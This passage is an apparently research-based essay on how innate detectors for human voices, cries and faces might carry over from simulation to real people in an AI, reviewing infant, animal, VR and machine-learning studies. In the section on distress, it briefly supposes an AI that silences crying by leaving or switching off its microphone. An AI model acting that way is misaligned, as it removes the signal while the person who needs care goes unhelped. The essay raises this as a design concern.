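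Vouloumanos argues in *When do babies develop a love of speech?* (2006) that part of the preference does not depend on experience. Her choice of comparison sound supports this. The mother's body muffles high frequencies, so the fetus hears mostly melody and rhythm. The computer-generated sound had the melody of speech, so a baby who had learned only the melody should have found both sounds about equally familiar. The monkey calls also support her argument, since the babies had presumably never heard a rhesus monkey. But a baby might generalize from its mother's voice to a monkey's, and even a few hours of hearing people talk after birth could have had an effect.

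Maurer and Werker reviewed how infants come to perceive language and faces. They concluded that some sensitivities, particularly to the broad structure of language, appear regardless of what the baby has heard before birth, while others clearly depend on it. An AI's developers could avoid uncertainty about the role of earlier hearing by testing the detector before the AI had heard anything.

*An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a detector with stricter requirements. On this theory, evolution gave humans an attentional bias instead of special machinery for grammar. The bias makes infants treat speech addressed to them, with eye contact and a rhythmic melody, as especially reliable evidence about the world. Reynolds suggests testing this with a study of newborns' preferences, a computer simulation that varies the strength of the bias, and measurements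 of blood flow in newborns' brains. These are predictions, so they add no new evidence for a voice detector. Reynolds also cites Byrnes, so the two theories are not fully independent. A detector that needed all these cues together would seldom fire on a radio, but it would miss a person calling from another room.

### Crying at another baby's cry

In 1971, Simner tested whether newborns cry when they hear real or artificial crying. According to *Contagious Crying Revisited* (Vreden, Renner and colleagues, 2025), three-day-old babies cried more at the cry of a baby about their own age than at white noise, the artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. Several teams have since replicated the basic effect. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos*, which reviews this research, says newborns are also slower to cry at monkeys' cries and at recordings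 of their own.

The artificial cry is not a clear case of failed transfer, because the older infant's real cry also had less effect. The babies were therefore not simply telling natural sounds from artificial ones. They may have been responding to a narrow range of pitch and rhythm, which a 1971 imitation could easily have missed.

Newborns' weak response to their own cries is harder to explain, because those cries have all the acoustic features of any newborn's cry and should trigger a simple detector. A familiar sound may be less upsetting. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf have argued that contagious crying may be a reaction to any new or unpleasant sound, with no emotion passing from one baby to another. The timing also fits poorly with a fast, reflex-like detector. In early experiments, babies heard cries for four to six minutes and usually became distressed only after two or three.

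Ruffman and colleagues then showed two-year-olds one-minute videos of a baby crying, laughing or babbling, and a video of a baby with a neutral expression accompanied by white noise matched to the acoustic properties of crying. The toddlers responded slightly negatively to both the crying and the noise, with no clear difference between them. They didn't respond differently to crying and babbling either. This suggests the sound alone could explain their reaction, though Vreden and colleagues point out that toddlers can probably control their feelings for a minute.

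Vreden and colleagues ran a larger test with 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and the United Kingdom. Each baby heard a minute of crying and a minute of one other sound: laughing, babbling or an artificial siren. The researchers had edited the siren to rise and fall in loudness like the cries. They covered the mothers' ears to keep them from reacting, and showed the babies a video of bubbles. They rated each baby's facial and vocal distress from 0 to 3 and measured the temperature of its nose, which changes with emotional arousal.

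The babies showed more distress at crying than at the siren, by 0.16 points on the scale, and their nose temperature changed by about 0.24 degrees more. These differences are small, but they count against the idea that crying is just an unpleasant noise. However, the siren matched only the changes in loudness of a cry, so some other acoustic feature could still be responsible. Laughter changed nose temperature about as much as crying did, which suggests that this measure reflects arousal in general. Babies of this age have also had months to learn what crying means, so the experiment cannot show that the response is innate.

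A detector for pain might also provide little information about who is in pain. Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024) report that pain cues override identity cues in babies' cries. If so, the Learning Subsystem would have to use other evidence to work out who is crying.

### Roughness

One acoustic feature of screams works well in synthetic sounds. Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Human Screams Occupy a Privileged Niche in the Communication Soundscape*, found that screams are rough, which means that their loudness fluctuates very fast. Live Science's *Screaming Triggers Alarm Bells in the Brain* gives the rate as 30 to 150 times a second, compared with 4 or 5 for ordinary speech. A computer can produce a simple rough sound by varying the loudness of a pure tone:

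s(t) = [1 + m cos(2πft)] cos(2πct)

Here c is the frequency of the tone, f is the number of fluctuations per second and m is their depth, from 0 for a steady tone to 1 for one that fades to silence in each cycle.

*Rough is salient* (Arnal and Gonçalves, 2025) reviews how rough sounds affect listeners. People locate rough screams, whether natural or synthetic, more efficiently than smooth voices of the same pitch. When Arnal's group played trains of clicks at 10 to 250 per second, listeners found them most unpleasant at about 40 per second. The extra unpleasantness disappeared above about 130, where the clicks merge into a continuous tone. Brain scans in the 2015 study showed that roughness engages structures below the cortex that quickly assess danger. Much of this evidence comes from one research group, but it shows that people react to roughness even without a natural voice.

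However, roughness is not specific to people. Arnal and colleagues also found it in artificial alarms. *Bats distress vocalizations carry fast amplitude modulations* lists infant cries, opera and hard rock as other sources, and *Roughness perception* adds the scraping of metal, stone and wood. A circuit that set the conspecific flag at every rough sound would treat a smoke alarm as a person. Roughness may be more useful for triggering the orienting reflex, after which other detectors could identify the source. Byrnes makes a similar point about a person who repeats "hey" in a louder and higher voice. He thinks loud and high sounds trigger orienting for reasons that need not involve speech, and that people learn from experience to use them on each other.

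Human screams do not always signal distress. *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls* distinguishes six types, some of them positive, and reports that listeners are better at telling apart the ones that do not signal alarm. In *The emotional canvas of human screams*, Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2021) asked people to rate 30 screams for six emotions. The ratings mainly separated anger, frustration and pain from surprise and happiness, and this contrast approximately followed a scream's length and roughness. A detector could therefore use these features to guess roughly whether a scream was happy, but it would misjudge some screams, such as those of children playing.

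### Deer and the cries of other species

Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede reported in 2014 that deer mothers respond to the distress cries of many other mammals. According to Scientific American, they played recordings to herds of mule deer and white-tailed deer on a Canadian farm over two summers. The cries came from young elands, marmots, bats, fur seals, sea lions, cats, dogs and humans. The mothers approached the loudspeaker if the pitch was close to that of a fawn's cry.

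Bat cries provide the best evidence on altered sounds. They are normally too high for deer to respond to, but Gizmodo reports that deer approached them after Lingle lowered the pitch with software. Pitch alone was probably not enough, since the deer ignored birdsong and a coyote's bark. Zielinski's *Mama deer respond to the cries of human babies* reports that white-tailed deer also ignored cries outside the pitch range of their own young, such as those of marmots and elands. The response therefore seems to require both the right pitch and something that the distress cries of young mammals share.

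A detector with these two requirements would probably transfer well from simulated to real babies, because a simulation can easily get the pitch right. It would also fire on kittens and seals. The deer's detector may not be innate, because the mothers had heard many fawns and could have learned what a fawn in trouble sounds like, then generalized to other species.

An animal may also approach a cry without being concerned for the one crying. A deer may come to drive off a predator. Arnal and Gonçalves mention that crocodiles are attracted to the cries of infant apes and humans, presumably to eat them.

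### Microphones, rooms and synthesizers

These experiments suggest several features that a sound detector could use. The table compares how well each would transfer from a simulation to a real microphone. Its entries are inferred from general acoustics, not from tests of an innate detector.

| Feature | In synthetic voices | Over a phone or in compressed audio | In an echoing room |
|---|---|---|---|
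| Pitch | Easy to copy | The lowest tone may be missing, but the overtones reveal it | Mostly survives |
| Speech rhythm | Easy to copy | Survives | Mostly survives |
| Roughness | Easy to add, but often absent from calm synthetic speech | Usually survives | Fades with distance |
| Loudness | Arbitrary | Unreliable | Falls with distance |

A traditional telephone line removes sound below about 300 hertz, which includes the pitch of most adult voices. Listeners still hear the pitch because a voice's overtones are evenly spaced. A detector that measured this spacing would also detect adults on the phone. One that looked for energy at the pitch itself would miss them, but would still detect most babies' cries, which are higher.

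Many microphones adjust their volume automatically, so a whisper and a shout can come out equally loud. Noise-suppression software could be worse, because it is designed to keep speech and remove everything else, and may remove a baby's cry before it reaches a detector. Heavy compression can also smooth out a scream's irregularities, especially if the method is designed for ordinary speech.

Echoes blur fast fluctuations more than slow ones. If reflected sound fades steadily, the share of a fluctuation's depth that survives in it is

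1 / √(1 + (2πfT/13.8)²)

where T is the time in seconds that the reflections take to fade by 60 decibels. In a furnished living room, T is about 0.5. Speech rhythm, at 4 fluctuations a second, then keeps 74 percent of its depth, while roughness at 40 a second keeps only 11 percent. Someone close to the speaker hears mostly direct sound, which stays rough. Where direct and reflected sound are equally strong, about half the roughness remains.

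This could produce a domain gap even if the simulated voices were perfect. Suppose developers tune a roughness detector in a simulation without echoes and set its threshold at 60 percent of full depth. The detector would catch every fully rough scream in the simulation but miss many real screams from across a room. Adding echoes to the simulation could prevent this, but the developers would first have to realize that the detector depended on roughness.

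### AI-generated voices

Synthetic speech has improved greatly since Simner's artificial cry, and criminals now use it to imitate people's relatives. Neuroscience News reported in June 2026 that people trust a cloned voice because of its timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's at the same pitch. The success of these scams shows that adults can respond to a synthetic voice as they would to a real one. But the scams reveal little about an innate detector, because the victims have learned to recognize the voice being imitated and also believe a story about an emergency.

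A more direct test would repeat the pacifier experiment with recorded speech and an AI-generated copy of it. Researchers could also repeat Simner's experiment with a modern synthetic cry, then remove its features one at a time until babies stopped responding. Equal responses to the real and artificial sounds would show that the software reproduces whatever cue newborns use. As with drawn faces, these experiments would test transfer only from real to artificial.

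### Sound compared with vision

Developers can use real human voices instead of synthetic ones, but they largely lack this option with faces. A recording played through a good loudspeaker is physically very close to the original voice, and a human actor can speak live through a simulated character. The actor's real face would be harder to fit onto a simulated body that moves and turns its head. Sound also reaches an AI in the dark, from behind and around corners.

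The same property causes false alarms, because recorded voices are common in homes. No acoustic detector can distinguish a voice on the phone, which usually belongs to a real person who is listening, from a recording of the same voice on an answering machine. The AI would need its world-model to tell them apart.

The evidence that voice detection is innate is also weaker than the evidence for faces, because no one can test a newborn who has never heard a voice. The evidence for faces is limited too. *Is there an innate face detection module in the human newborn?* (Wilkinson, 2026) found only five studies of babies in their first hour, which showed a robust preference for one face-like pattern but not another.

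Neither sense is a reliable guide to suffering. Someone who has fainted makes no noise, and a person in severe pain may keep quiet out of pride or fear. Upbringing may also affect how much distress people show. Vreden and colleagues cite research in which mothers in rural African communities preferred babies who showed little emotion, but they found no difference in their own study between the visible reactions of Ugandan and British babies. People can also fake distress by screaming or sobbing. An AI that helped whenever someone sobbed would teach people to fake distress more often.

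Making cries unpleasant to an AI would not by itself make it kind. Arnal and Gonçalves note that parents of babies who scream persistently often suffer from exhaustion and depression, and that some shake the baby. An AI that disliked only the sound could end it by comforting the child, but also by leaving the room or switching off its microphone. In Byrnes's circuit, the penalty comes from the thought of someone suffering, so silence alone would not remove it. He admits in the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that people sometimes escape such thoughts, for example by quitting a job with traumatized clients or dropping a friend who is always miserable.

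## How people and monkeys respond to rendered beings and robots

Like the experiments on newborns, studies of how people and monkeys react to robots and computer-generated figures test whether responses to real beings transfer to artificial ones. They also test more than an innate detector, because the participants have had years to learn.

The early parts of a response can occur without the later ones. Someone may look at a figure without any bodily reaction, sweat while knowing that nothing is real, or feel sorry for a victim without helping.

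### A virtual obedience experiment

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and an actor played the stranger, but the volunteers did not know this. In one version, 65 percent of volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew she was not real.

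The participants sat among large screens that made the woman appear life-sized behind a window. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her throughout. She complained more and more, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward at the second-to-last of the 20 shocks. The other 11 met her for a few seconds and then only read her answers as text, which included no protests.

All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Six of the 23 who could see her stopped early, although three left out only the last shock, after she had slumped. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group. Slater's team had put hundreds of people through virtual environments since the early 1990s, and at most about five had left early, all because of simulator sickness.

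The two groups also behaved differently when the woman did not answer. At the first of two silences near the end, participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her answer incorrect, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Two later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her. The average heart rate of participants who could see her rose from 74 beats per minute at the start of the test to 78 at the end, while the text group's did not change significantly.

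Skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat, was similar in the two groups for the early shocks and diverged as the protests grew. If a detector responded only to a person's presence, the groups should have differed from the first shock, so the woman's apparent suffering probably mattered more than her face. But the groups were so small that an early difference could have been missed. In a pilot test, three people saw a version of her that never protested, and one still reported seeing signs of discomfort.

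The design cannot separate the effects of seeing her, hearing her and hearing her protest. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how people would have responded to her voice alone or to written protests. The experiment does show that a response does not require much realism, since nobody could have mistaken her for a real woman. Slater and colleagues judged the reactions similar to those in Milgram's experiments but less intense. Her protests were also milder than those of Milgram's actor, so the weaker reactions may have had little to do with her being artificial.

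### Distress, concern and help

Of the 23 participants who could see the woman, 17 gave her every shock. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) describes the traditional explanation of such obedience, that people under an authority attend only to its demands and become insensitive to the victim. The long waits and the hints in the 2006 experiment do not fit this explanation well. Some participants said they could continue only by repeatedly reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. Knowing that she was artificial helped them go on but did not remove the stress.

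This stress may have been people's own anxiety rather than concern for her. Psychologists distinguish personal distress, which is anxiety at seeing someone suffer, from empathic concern, which is sympathy for the sufferer. *Is it the real deal?*, a 2015 review of responses to virtual characters, describes a brain-imaging version of the virtual Milgram experiment in which people's brain responses to the character in pain varied with their personal distress but not with their empathic concern.

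The difference matters when helping someone means giving something up. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* reports an experiment in which people in a brain scanner chose whether to give up money to spare another person electric shocks. During these choices, empathic concern was associated with activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, and personal distress with activity in the amygdala and midbrain. In the virtual version, participants knew they could leave at any time, so we can't tell from their stress and delays how much they would have given up for a rendered person.

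### The uncanny valley

Slater's crude figure had a strong effect, but a more realistic figure may not have a stronger one. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people's liking for a robot rises as it becomes more humanlike, drops sharply when it looks almost human, and rises again for real people. The drop is called the uncanny valley. Princeton University's *Like humans, monkeys fall into the 'uncanny valley'* (2009) explains that people can enjoy looking at a doll or a cartoon but feel revulsion at a face that is close to human and clearly not human.

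If Mori is right, developers cannot test an AI's responses to a few crude figures and extend the trend to real people. The cause of the valley also matters, and *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley* (Carp, Santistevan and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of explanations. In the first, humans evolved an aversion to faces that look slightly wrong, because such faces can be a sign of disease. In the second, the unease comes from what people have learned about the differences between humans and machines.

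An AI would have the first kind of valley only if its designers built in a similar aversion. The second kind could arise by itself and work against real humans. An AI that had learned what people look like from rendered figures might see real people, with their pores and uneven features, as almost but not quite right.

Monkeys can help test the explanations because they presumably know nothing about the difference between animals and machines. Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar reported in *Monkey visual behavior falls into the uncanny valley* (2009) that macaques spent less time looking at realistic synthetic monkey faces than at either real faces or crude synthetic ones. But they tested only five animals. Carp and colleagues point out that the crude face was gray with red pupils, while the realistic one was in color, so the monkeys may have looked at the crude face because it was strange. *Macaque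 Gaze Responses to the Primatar*, a 2020 experiment with a different virtual head, found no uncanny valley in either of two macaque species.

Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*, built a more convincing head. They based its shape on brain-scanner images and its movements on recordings of real monkeys, then made three simpler versions by removing first the fur, then the color, and finally the surface itself, which left a wireframe. Eight rhesus macaques watched two-second videos of these heads and of a real monkey:

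| Video | Median number of looks at the face | Median time on the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Wireframe | 5.25 | 0.19 seconds |
| Gray, without fur | 4.50 | 0.14 seconds |
| Color, without fur | 4.65 | 0.19 seconds |
| Realistic avatar | 5.05 | 0.22 seconds |
| Real monkey | 5.24 | 0.66 seconds |

The uncanny valley lies at the two intermediate versions, and the realistic avatar is mostly outside it. A developer who had tested only the wireframe and the gray head would have wrongly expected the monkeys to look even less often at a real monkey. The monkeys still looked at the avatar slightly less often than at a real face, and they spent only a third as long looking at its mouth.

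The monkeys looked at the wireframe as often as at the real monkey, so looking alone reveals little about whether they treated a head as another monkey. Their facial expressions are better evidence. Only the realistic avatar evoked expressions comparable to those the real monkey evoked. However, just three of the eight monkeys made clear expressions, and two of these did so only in the first block of trials.

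*Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception* (Martini, Bognár and colleagues, July 2026) extended the experiment to whole bodies. Eight other macaques looked about equally often at videos of a realistic animated monkey and at matching videos of a real one. Removing the fur, the color and the surface again produced a valley, with the gray body at the bottom. The valley was shallower when Martini and colleagues counted only looks at the monkey's body. Martin Giese worked on both this experiment and Siebert's, so their agreement is not fully independent.

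Carp and colleagues took a different approach, showing 11 macaques four artificial faces that became less realistic in steps but all kept their hair and natural coloring. The number and length of looks showed no uncanny valley, though the monkeys looked away from the most realistic artificial face slightly more often. They also spent less time looking at real mouths than at artificial ones, the reverse of what Siebert's monkeys did.

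These results conflict less if the dip comes from missing features rather than from a certain level of realism. Siebert and Martini removed fur and color, and both found a dip, while Carp kept them and mostly did not. If so, a simulated person with coarse but complete features might be a better substitute for a real one than a finely modeled person without hair. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly, and a monkey can look at something out of curiosity, fear or boredom as well as preference.

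### Androids and AI-generated faces

People's ratings show an uncanny valley, but their brains' first responses to an android and to a human are hard to tell apart. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*, Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 29 people as they looked at photographs of humans, androids and mechanical robots. Participants rated the androids least likable, friendly and relaxing. A second experiment replaced the robots with people in silicone or Halloween masks.

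The average electrical responses to androids and humans did not differ convincingly. A pattern-recognition program could still use the electrical activity to identify which of the two a person was looking at, with at most 62 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It succeeded mainly in two periods. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the first, 100 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared, to simple differences between the images. They suggest the second, at around 600 milliseconds, may correspond to the feeling of unease.

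This timing would fit a crude detector that fires on both androids and humans, followed by a slower, learned judgment that something is wrong. But scalp recordings mainly pick up the cortex, so they cannot show whether a detector in the brainstem fired.

The learned judgment often fails with AI-generated faces too. In *When fakes feel real* (October 2026), Washburn, Lin and colleagues analyzed ratings from 147 adults, who each saw 40 photographs of real people and 40 artificial faces. On average, the participants rated the artificial faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in adults over 60. The anterior insula, a brain region involved in noticing untrustworthy faces, was less active when people looked at artificial faces, and also when they rated a face as more real.

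People can therefore judge generated faces as more realistic than real ones. Washburn and colleagues suggest that this happens because image generators tend to reproduce the most common features in their training data, and average-looking faces feel familiar. If so, a detector that developers tuned on such faces might be too narrow and miss real people who look unusual.

*Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) complicates this explanation. Participants remembered AI-generated faces more accurately than real ones, although typical faces are usually harder to remember than distinctive ones. Washburn and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a generator from around 2020, and removed images with obvious flaws by hand. Faces from current generators may not be average in the same way.

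Eye movements do not reliably reveal what a viewer fails to notice. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a September 2026 review, found no stable difference in how people look at synthetic and real faces. In one experiment it covers, warning people to expect fakes affected their eye movements more consistently than whether a face was fake. It also cites an experiment with deepfake videos in which viewers were least accurate on the most difficult fakes, even though their gaze was more concentrated around the altered parts of the face. Their eyes may have gone to flaws they did not consciously recognize.

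### Robots in pain

Robots usually look much less human than these images, yet people still respond to a robot's apparent injuries. *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography* (Suzuki, Galli and colleagues, 2015) showed 15 adults pictures of human and robot hands in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger, and in harmless ones. The later part of one brain response was larger for the painful pictures with both kinds of hand. The early part increased only for human hands, but the statistical evidence for this difference was marginal. The pictures had no faces or voices, so innate detectors for these cannot explain the response, but the participants' knowledge of knives and fingers probably can.

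In an earlier brain-imaging experiment, *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots*, Rosenthal-von der Putten, Schulte and colleagues showed 14 people videos of a person, a robot and an object being treated affectionately or violently. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported that brain activity followed the same patterns for the robot and the person. But a later paper, *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* by Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), notes that violence toward the person produced different activity from violence toward the robot. It also mentions that the robot resembled a baby dinosaur, so people may have been responding to it as an animal.

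Chin and colleagues used a wider range of robots and humans, all with faces. They edited the pictures so that a needle seemed to pierce the cheek, and asked 39 students how much pain each face was feeling. The students gave humans higher ratings overall, but the needle raised the ratings for robots by about as much as for humans. When an online group described the same pictures in their own words, "pain" was the most common word for both, though "broken" was also among the ten most common words for robots.

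The students' brain activity showed no such effects. Chin and colleagues measured blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex with light sensors on the forehead, and found no significant difference between humans and robots, or between faces with and without a needle, even for humans. Because the method missed a difference that the students clearly saw, its results are poor evidence that the brain treats human and robot pain alike.

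Getting to know a robot does not quickly change these responses. In *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (2019), 26 people had brain scans before and after taking a social robot home for a week. During the scans, they watched a person and a robot react to electrical stimulation with pain or pleasure. Brain activity weakens when the same thing is repeated, so if people had come to process robot pain more like human pain, seeing one should have weakened the response to the other more after the week than before it. It did not, and the response to the robot's pain did not grow either. But a week is short, and people could become attached to their own robot without responding more strongly to robot pain.

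### Attachment to text

Some people also become attached to chatbots they know only through text. Blake Lemoine, the engineer who tried to help LaMDA, had been communicating with it in writing. Text has no face, voice or gait, so an innate detector cannot directly trigger such an attachment.

Byrnes's theory can still explain it through the learned assessor. Over years of letters and messages from real people, the assessor has learned that this kind of writing comes from a person, so a fluent reply can set the conspecific flag on its own. If an AI had learned about people only through text, its assessor would not have learned this link, because no detector would ever have supplied a ground-truth signal.

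The theory's versions also differ on how long the attachment should last. If the assessor learns whenever someone attends to what they see, the absence of a face or voice counts as evidence that no person is there, and the attachment should fade over months of chatting. If it learns only when a detector fires, chatting should leave the attachment intact. Researchers could follow new users of text-only companions to see which happens, though people might stay interested for other reasons, such as the chatbot's flattery and advice.

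Only one of the 11 people in Slater's text group wanted to stop, so writing alone does not always have much effect. But the character's text never expressed any pain. A fairer test would present the same protests to one group as text, to another as speech, and to a third as speech from a visible figure. If the response grew with each addition, that would suggest that voices and faces have an effect beyond that of the words.

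Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that such responses are not empathy. Standard philosophical accounts define empathizing as taking up another's point of view, and Currie argues that ChatGPT has no emotions, values or interests from which to form one. This argument concerns what counts as empathy, so people could still feel protective toward a chatbot even if it is correct. Currie allows that readers can empathize with characters in novels, because they can imagine what those characters want. A companion chatbot that plays a character with its own past and wishes might qualify in the same way, at least as fiction.

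### When real beings get no response

People can also fail to respond to beings with real faces and voices. *Social drives 1* gives the example of indifference to the suffering of slaves. Sympathy can fail because nothing sets the conspecific flag, but also because the observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, considers them unimportant, or believes they are doing fine.

Slave owners saw their slaves' faces and heard their voices every day, so any crude detectors for faces and voices presumably fired. The owners' indifference must then have come mainly from later steps. *Is it the real deal?* describes a milder example from a virtual experiment. Football supporters talked with a computer-generated man, whom another character then attacked. They were more likely to step in physically if the victim supported their own club, even though his club had no bearing on whether he looked and sounded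 like a person. The result fits Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting, though ordinary group loyalty could explain it without his circuit.

Byrnes thinks looking away is the simplest way to avoid the discomfort of sympathy, so he finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is that they enjoy imagining how others would admire their compassion, and part is that anxiety can hold their attention against their will. An AI with a sympathy circuit but without this enjoyment or anxiety might look away more often than people do, even if its detectors worked perfectly.

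To find the step at which a response fails, researchers would have to measure whether the same participants turn their eyes to a face, show a change in heart rate, and give up money to prevent a shock. If only their eyes responded, a better detector would not fix the failure.

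## Machine detectors trained on synthetic humans and tested on real ones

Experiments on people and animals test transfer only from real faces to artificial ones, but software can be tested in the reverse direction. Researchers can train a detector only on rendered people, test it on photographs, and compare it with an identical system trained on photographs. Most do this to protect privacy or avoid labeling pictures by hand, but their results directly measure the domain gap.

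The gap varies by task. Setting Byrnes's conspecific flag only requires detecting a person, while Cannell's empathy circuits also have to read expressions. Neither theory needs the innate circuit to identify individuals, but researchers have measured that task most thoroughly.

### Finding a person

At Microsoft, Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues (2025), in *DAViD*, trained neural networks on 300,000 rendered images of faces, upper bodies and whole bodies, then tested them on photographs. One task was to separate a person from the background, which is close to what a person detector does. They scored the predicted outlines on a set of real portraits called P3M:

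| Training | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Rendered people only | 14.83 |
| Real portraits only | 12.30 |
| Rendered people, then real portraits | 9.12 |

Training on rendered people alone led to about 20 percent more error than training on real portraits. Part of the difference came from conflicting definitions, such as whether an object in someone's hand counts as part of the person. On two other sets of real portraits, the network trained only on rendered people did better than every earlier system in the comparison.

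These results are encouraging, but the test pictures were all portraits. The results therefore show how precisely a network outlines a person who is there, but not how often it would fire on a doll or a coat on a hook. The rendered people also relied heavily on real data, since their skin textures came from high-resolution scans of real faces.

Rendering quality made a large difference. Saleh and colleagues also trained networks to judge depth, using similar numbers of images from three sources. On real people, the network trained on coarse body scans made about twice the error of the one trained on the team's own detailed figures. So if a network trained on one renderer's images works on real people, that is only weak evidence that a network trained on another's will too.

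The gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones has been wider for hands than for whole people. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) compared systems that find hands and the objects they are holding in first-person images. It used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that both misses and false alarms reduce. On VISOR, a test set of real images, systems trained only on synthetic images scored about 35 points lower than those trained on real ones. The paper attributes the gap to limited realism, the difficulty of simulating how hands grip things, and unsuitable backgrounds and objects.

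In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a hand detector lost 15.2 points on real images when trained only on synthetic ones. Adding synthetic images to real ones in two stages raised the score by 8.7 points over real images alone, but this could be chance, because there were only three training runs of each kind. The gain was 18.1 points on photographs of gloved hands, which were unlike the real training images.

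In the same experiment, a synthetic test overstated the drop in performance nearly fourfold. A detector trained on real bare hands lost 47.3 points on synthetic gloves but only 12.7 on real ones.

Some of these gaps don't come from how a person looks. The survey *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) also lists differences in the camera, the surroundings, the complexity of the background and the arrangement of the scene. A detector trained on perfectly simulated people could therefore still fail in a cluttered kitchen.

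Training on rendered people became a serious alternative to photographs only a few years ago. In *Fake it till you make it* (2021), Wood and colleagues used rendered faces to train networks that locate points such as the corners of the eyes and label the parts of a face. The networks matched the best existing results. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 sets of synthetic faces, reports that the images cost about $7,200 per 100,000. *PeopleSansPeople* (2021) introduced a generator that places 3D human figures in highly randomized scenes.

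### Identifying a person

In a face recognition test, a model usually has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared training sets by how accurate the resulting models were, on average, on five tests with real faces. Training on CASIA-WebFace, the usual set of real faces, with about 500,000 photographs, gave 94.7 percent.

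Training on the same number of images from *DigiFace-1M* (2022), a set of rendered faces based on scans of 511 people, gives an average accuracy of 83.5 percent. Compared with training on real photographs, accuracy falls from 99.5 to 95.4 percent on an easy test and from 94.9 to 77.0 percent on photographs taken up to 30 years apart. More than doubling the number of rendered images raised the average by only about two points. Another team raised it to 88.1 percent by using an image generator to make the rendered faces look more realistic.

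Recognition systems trained on faces made entirely by image generators do much better. The best set reaches 94.1 percent with 500,000 images and 95.7 percent with 6 million. However, most of these generators learned from photographs of real people, sometimes from CASIA-WebFace, so the recognition system learns about real faces indirectly. DigiFace-1M is a closer parallel to a simulation built from game technology. But developers who want a detector to transfer to real people, and don't mind using real photographs, could have an image generator draw the faces in their simulation.

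A public competition, *Second FRCSyn-onGoing* (2024), provides a cleaner comparison because each team had to train the same system twice, once on CASIA-WebFace alone and once with synthetic faces. The winning entries had these average accuracies on four real test sets:

| Synthetic training set | With synthetic faces | With real faces alone |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500,000 synthetic images | 91.93% | 94.73% |
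| Unlimited synthetic images | 93.50% | 93.52% |
| Up to 500,000 synthetic images plus the real ones | 95.42% | 93.38% |

Although the second row shows a near tie, the system that learned from synthetic faces was more than three points worse on a set balanced by ethnicity and three points better on faces with masks or sunglasses. It also learned partly by copying an existing recognition model, which may have learned from real faces.

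Synthetic faces can also correct for imbalances in datasets of real faces. A system trained only on synthetic faces was 96.8 percent accurate for Asian women, compared with 85.7 percent when trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace. Its accuracy for white men was slightly lower, at 97.9 percent compared with 98.4. A simulation with a balanced population might likewise keep a detector from consistently missing the same groups of people.

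More synthetic faces bring diminishing returns. *Hybrid Generative Fusion for Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Dataset Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in another competition, which reached 84.4 percent accuracy with 10,000 synthetic people and 86.8 percent with 100,000. On the hardest of the three tests, the larger set raised accuracy only from 69 to 72 percent.

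The newest results come from a competition to adapt CLIP using only synthetic faces (Chettaoui, Ozgur and colleagues, 2026, *IJCB-AFMFR 2026*). CLIP is an OpenAI model already trained on images and captions from the web, and it averaged 86.4 percent on five tests with real faces before the adaptation. The best entry reached 95.5 percent with about 3 million synthetic images. The organizers' own method, trained on real faces instead, reached 94.3 percent with CASIA-WebFace and 95.6 percent with a larger set. But CLIP's original training data must have included many photographs of people, an advantage that a detector trained from scratch in a simulation would not have.

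Testing on synthetic faces can hide a system's failure on real ones. One early system scored 99.98 percent on its developers' synthetic test, but when others reproduced the work, it scored only about 84 percent on the real test that the synthetic one imitated. Newer synthetic tests are useful for ranking systems. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and Ouédraogo, 2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets, and the two best synthetic sets agreed with the real ones about as well as the real ones agreed with each other. But even the top-ranked detector may have a poor hit rate on real people, and a ranking would not reveal it.

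### Expressions and movement

There is much less evidence on reading expressions. *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (2018) mentions a neural network that learned from synthetic faces to classify action units, the small muscle movements that make up an expression, and matched the best results of the time on real faces. This gives some support to Cannell's proposal, but detecting a raised lip corner is not the same as detecting happiness, and real expressions may be subtler or more mixed than animated ones.

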